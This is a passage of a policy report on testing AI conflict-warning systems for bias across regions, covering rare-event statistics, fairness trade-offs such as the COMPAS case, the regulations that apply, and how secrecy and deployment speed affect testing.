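| Recall in two regions | 80% and 70% | 294 events in each |
| Precision in two regions | 50% and 30% | 93 alerts in each |
| False alarm rate in two regions | 5% and 10% | 435 cases without violence in each |
| Calibration in one region | 10% stated, 20% actual | 86 forecasts |

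If violence escalates in 1% of district-months, a region with 100 districts has about one escalation a month. An evaluator would need nearly seven years of data to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 60%. She would actually need longer, because this estimate treats events as independent, and a model that detects one month of a war will probably detect the next. If escalations came in runs of six months, with a correlation of 0.5 between the model's results within a run, she would need 3.5 times as many events, or almost 24 years of data.

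Dividing the data further makes this problem worse and also produces false findings of bias. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons of an unbiased model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore choose the few most important comparisons in advance and treat findings from the rest as leads for further testing.

For very rare threats, an evaluator cannot realistically wait for enough cases to settle whether a model is biased. Suppose mass killings begin in two countries a year, one with good media coverage and one without. Collecting 82 cases in each group would take 82 years. After four years, a model might have caught three of the four cases in well-covered countries and one of the four in the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time, even though it looks like serious bias.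 Equal scores would be just as inconclusive. The evaluator should therefore report the result as "undecided" rather than write that she found no significant bias.

For rare threats such as massacres, the evaluator can still compare false alarm rates between regions even when she can't compare recall, because there are many months without a massacre.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) mentions a commercial system that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without a list of the system's other predictions, a reader can't tell how many invasions it missed or how many it wrongly predicted. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could yet predict such events consistently, and named scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles.

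### Why an imperfect system cannot be equal on every measure

Even with unlimited data, an evaluator will find some differences between regions that no developer could remove. Researchers worked this out during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups, and both claims were true.

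Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures are tied together by an equation:

false alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and recall, their false alarm rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal precision and recall, the false alarm rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

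The same thing happens with conflict warnings. Suppose a northern and a southern region each have 1,000 district-months, and violence escalates in 200 of the northern ones and 50 of the southern ones. An agency can make any two of the three measures equal across the regions, but the third will then differ.

| What the agency makes equal | Precision, north / south | Recall, north / south | False alarm rate, north / south |
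|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 4% |
| Precision and false alarm rate | 50% / 50% | 17% / 80% | 4% / 4% |
| Recall and false alarm rate | 50% / 17% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |

In the first row, a peaceful northern district is almost five times as likely to get a false alarm as a peaceful southern one. In the second row, the two false alarm rates are equal, but the system misses five in six northern escalations. In the third row, five in six southern alerts are false.

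Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities before any threshold is set. If a model is calibrated in the north, the risks it assigns to the 1,000 northern district-months must add up to 200, the number of escalations. Suppose it assigns an average risk of 60% to the months in which violence escalated. Those months account for 120 of the 200, leaving 80 for the 800 peaceful months, an average of 10%. In the south, the total must be 50. The same 60% average accounts for 30, leaving 20 for the 950 peaceful months, an average of 2.1%.

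Peaceful northern districts therefore get higher scores than peaceful southern ones, although the model is calibrated in both regions and recognises escalations equally well. The average scores for peaceful months can match only if the model gives every escalation a risk of 100% and every peaceful month a risk of 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a panel of human analysts.

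Later researchers have argued that the conflict between measures matters less in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the competing measures once small differences were allowed. This is more encouraging for groups with similar base rates than for war, where one region may have many times as much violence as another. If the agency in the example let southern precision fall from 50% to 40%, the southern false alarm rate would rise only from about 4% to 6%, still far below the north's 20%.

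*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows people to change their behaviour in response to the rule, and shows that equal precision and equal error rates are then possible together. By Chouldechova's equation, however, an imperfect system can achieve both only if those responses equalise the base rates. For a conflict warning system, that would mean preventing enough violence in the north to make it as peaceful as the south. Agencies should try to do this, but it is a goal for their mediators and does not excuse a gap in precision or error rates in today's alerts.

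### What the user of a warning has to choose

The right measure of bias depends on what follows an alert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false alarm rates for a decision to detain someone. A doctor who sets one threshold for all patients needs calibrated scores.

An agency that sends food or mediators after an alert is much like the screening clinic, so it should first check whether recall is equal. An agency whose alerts bring soldiers or curfews should pay more attention to false alarms. A ministry that compares risks across many countries and decides each case separately needs calibration above all.

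Agencies can make recall or false alarm rates more equal across regions by setting a different threshold for each region. But a district with a 12% risk might then get help in the south and not in the north, and officials would have to defend that to northerners who face the same danger. One workable arrangement is to keep the published probabilities calibrated, set a separate threshold for each kind of response, and publish the resulting misses and false alarms for each region, so that the people affected can at least see which inequality the agency has accepted.

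Before accepting any of these trade-offs, the agency should check that the base rates really differ. Chouldechova warns that her data recorded new arrests or charges, not new crimes, and that American police clear fewer than half of violent crimes. If only a quarter of southern escalations were recorded, the true number would be 200, the same as in the north. The missing reports would then be causing the conflict between the measures, and officials might be debating how to distribute errors when they should be paying for better information from the south.

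### Which rules require a test

None of the main rules on military or civilian AI requires the full test described here. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, comes closest. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and it sets accuracy requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, however, providers may assess their own systems.

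The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs it. Its high-risk list includes some uses in policing and border control, but not civilian forecasts of war between or within states. A foreign ministry could therefore rely on an untested conflict model without breaking the Act's high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

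A US defence department directive of January 2023 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun quote its commitment to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The directive binds the department's own staff. It may not cover a system that only warns or advises, because such a system is not a weapon.

The AI strategy that the US defence secretary issued in January 2026 also binds the department and covers its use of AI more broadly. It treats bias mainly as a matter of ideology, requiring benchmarks for "model objectivity" and ruling out models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers. A model could pass such a benchmark and still miss twice as many attacks in one region as in another.

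International statements are weaker still. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that calls for proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in military AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, groups of states have submitted papers about racial and gender bias, but Blanchard and Bruun found in December 2024 that the outcome documents did not reflect the issue.

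| Rule | Does it bind? | What it covers | Does it mention bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as law | High-risk civilian systems | Yes, in its duties on data |
| US directive, 2023 | Yes, within the department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, "unintended bias" |
| US AI strategy, 2026 | Yes, within the department | The department's use of AI | Mainly as ideological slant |
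| UK defence policy, 2022 | As ministry policy | AI in British defence | Yes, as a risk of discrimination |
| Political declaration, 2023 | No | Military AI of endorsing states | Yes, "unintended bias" |

### Secrecy and speed

Secrecy is one of two serious objections that defence officials have to outside tests. A realistic test may need secret intelligence, and publishing the results could show an enemy where the system is weakest. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, admit that even researchers who specialise in military AI have to make educated guesses about some systems.

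Secret systems should still be tested, though secrecy is a good reason to restrict who runs the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that US agencies design common tests for AI in nuclear command systems and run them inside the government. The tests would include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This is one policy fellow's proposal, and the evaluators would still work for the institutions that want to use the systems. Evaluators with security clearance who report to a legislature or an inspector general would be more independent.

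An agency could also show that it hasn't changed a secret forecast without making the forecast public. It would publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from its file of forecasts. Years later, an evaluator with security clearance could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the file. The agency would have to register only one file per period, because otherwise it could publish hashes of a hundred different files and later show the evaluator only the most accurate one.

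Much conflict forecasting does not need secrecy. The Government of Canada's *Fast forward* is an open contest in which the defence department offers prizes of up to $150,000 for models that forecast emerging crises. Teams use public data to predict deaths in armed conflict, with VIEWS as technical partner. A defence ministry can therefore have forecasting methods tested in public, although the contest does not measure the accuracy of systems that the ministry runs on secret intelligence.

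The objection about speed is harder to answer. The January 2026 strategy sets a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In a region with one escalation a month, a 30-day trial would include only one event. Several new generations of the model could be released before a full live test was finished.

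Evaluators can shorten the wait by testing each new version on the same private set of past cases, though the events must have happened after that version's training data end. They can also find large faults with a short test. They need only 23 events in each region to distinguish 80% recall from 40%, and a month of forecasts for several hundred peaceful districts may reveal a large gap in false alarms. Smaller gaps take longer to detect, so the agency could run the new version alongside the old one and compare them every month before letting the new version issue alerts.

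Officers have no time to test a model during a crisis, which makes earlier tests more important. If an agency has to use a model before the test results are in, it can note on the alert which figures are missing, in words brief enough for an officer with ten minutes to decide, for example "recall in this region unknown, four past events".
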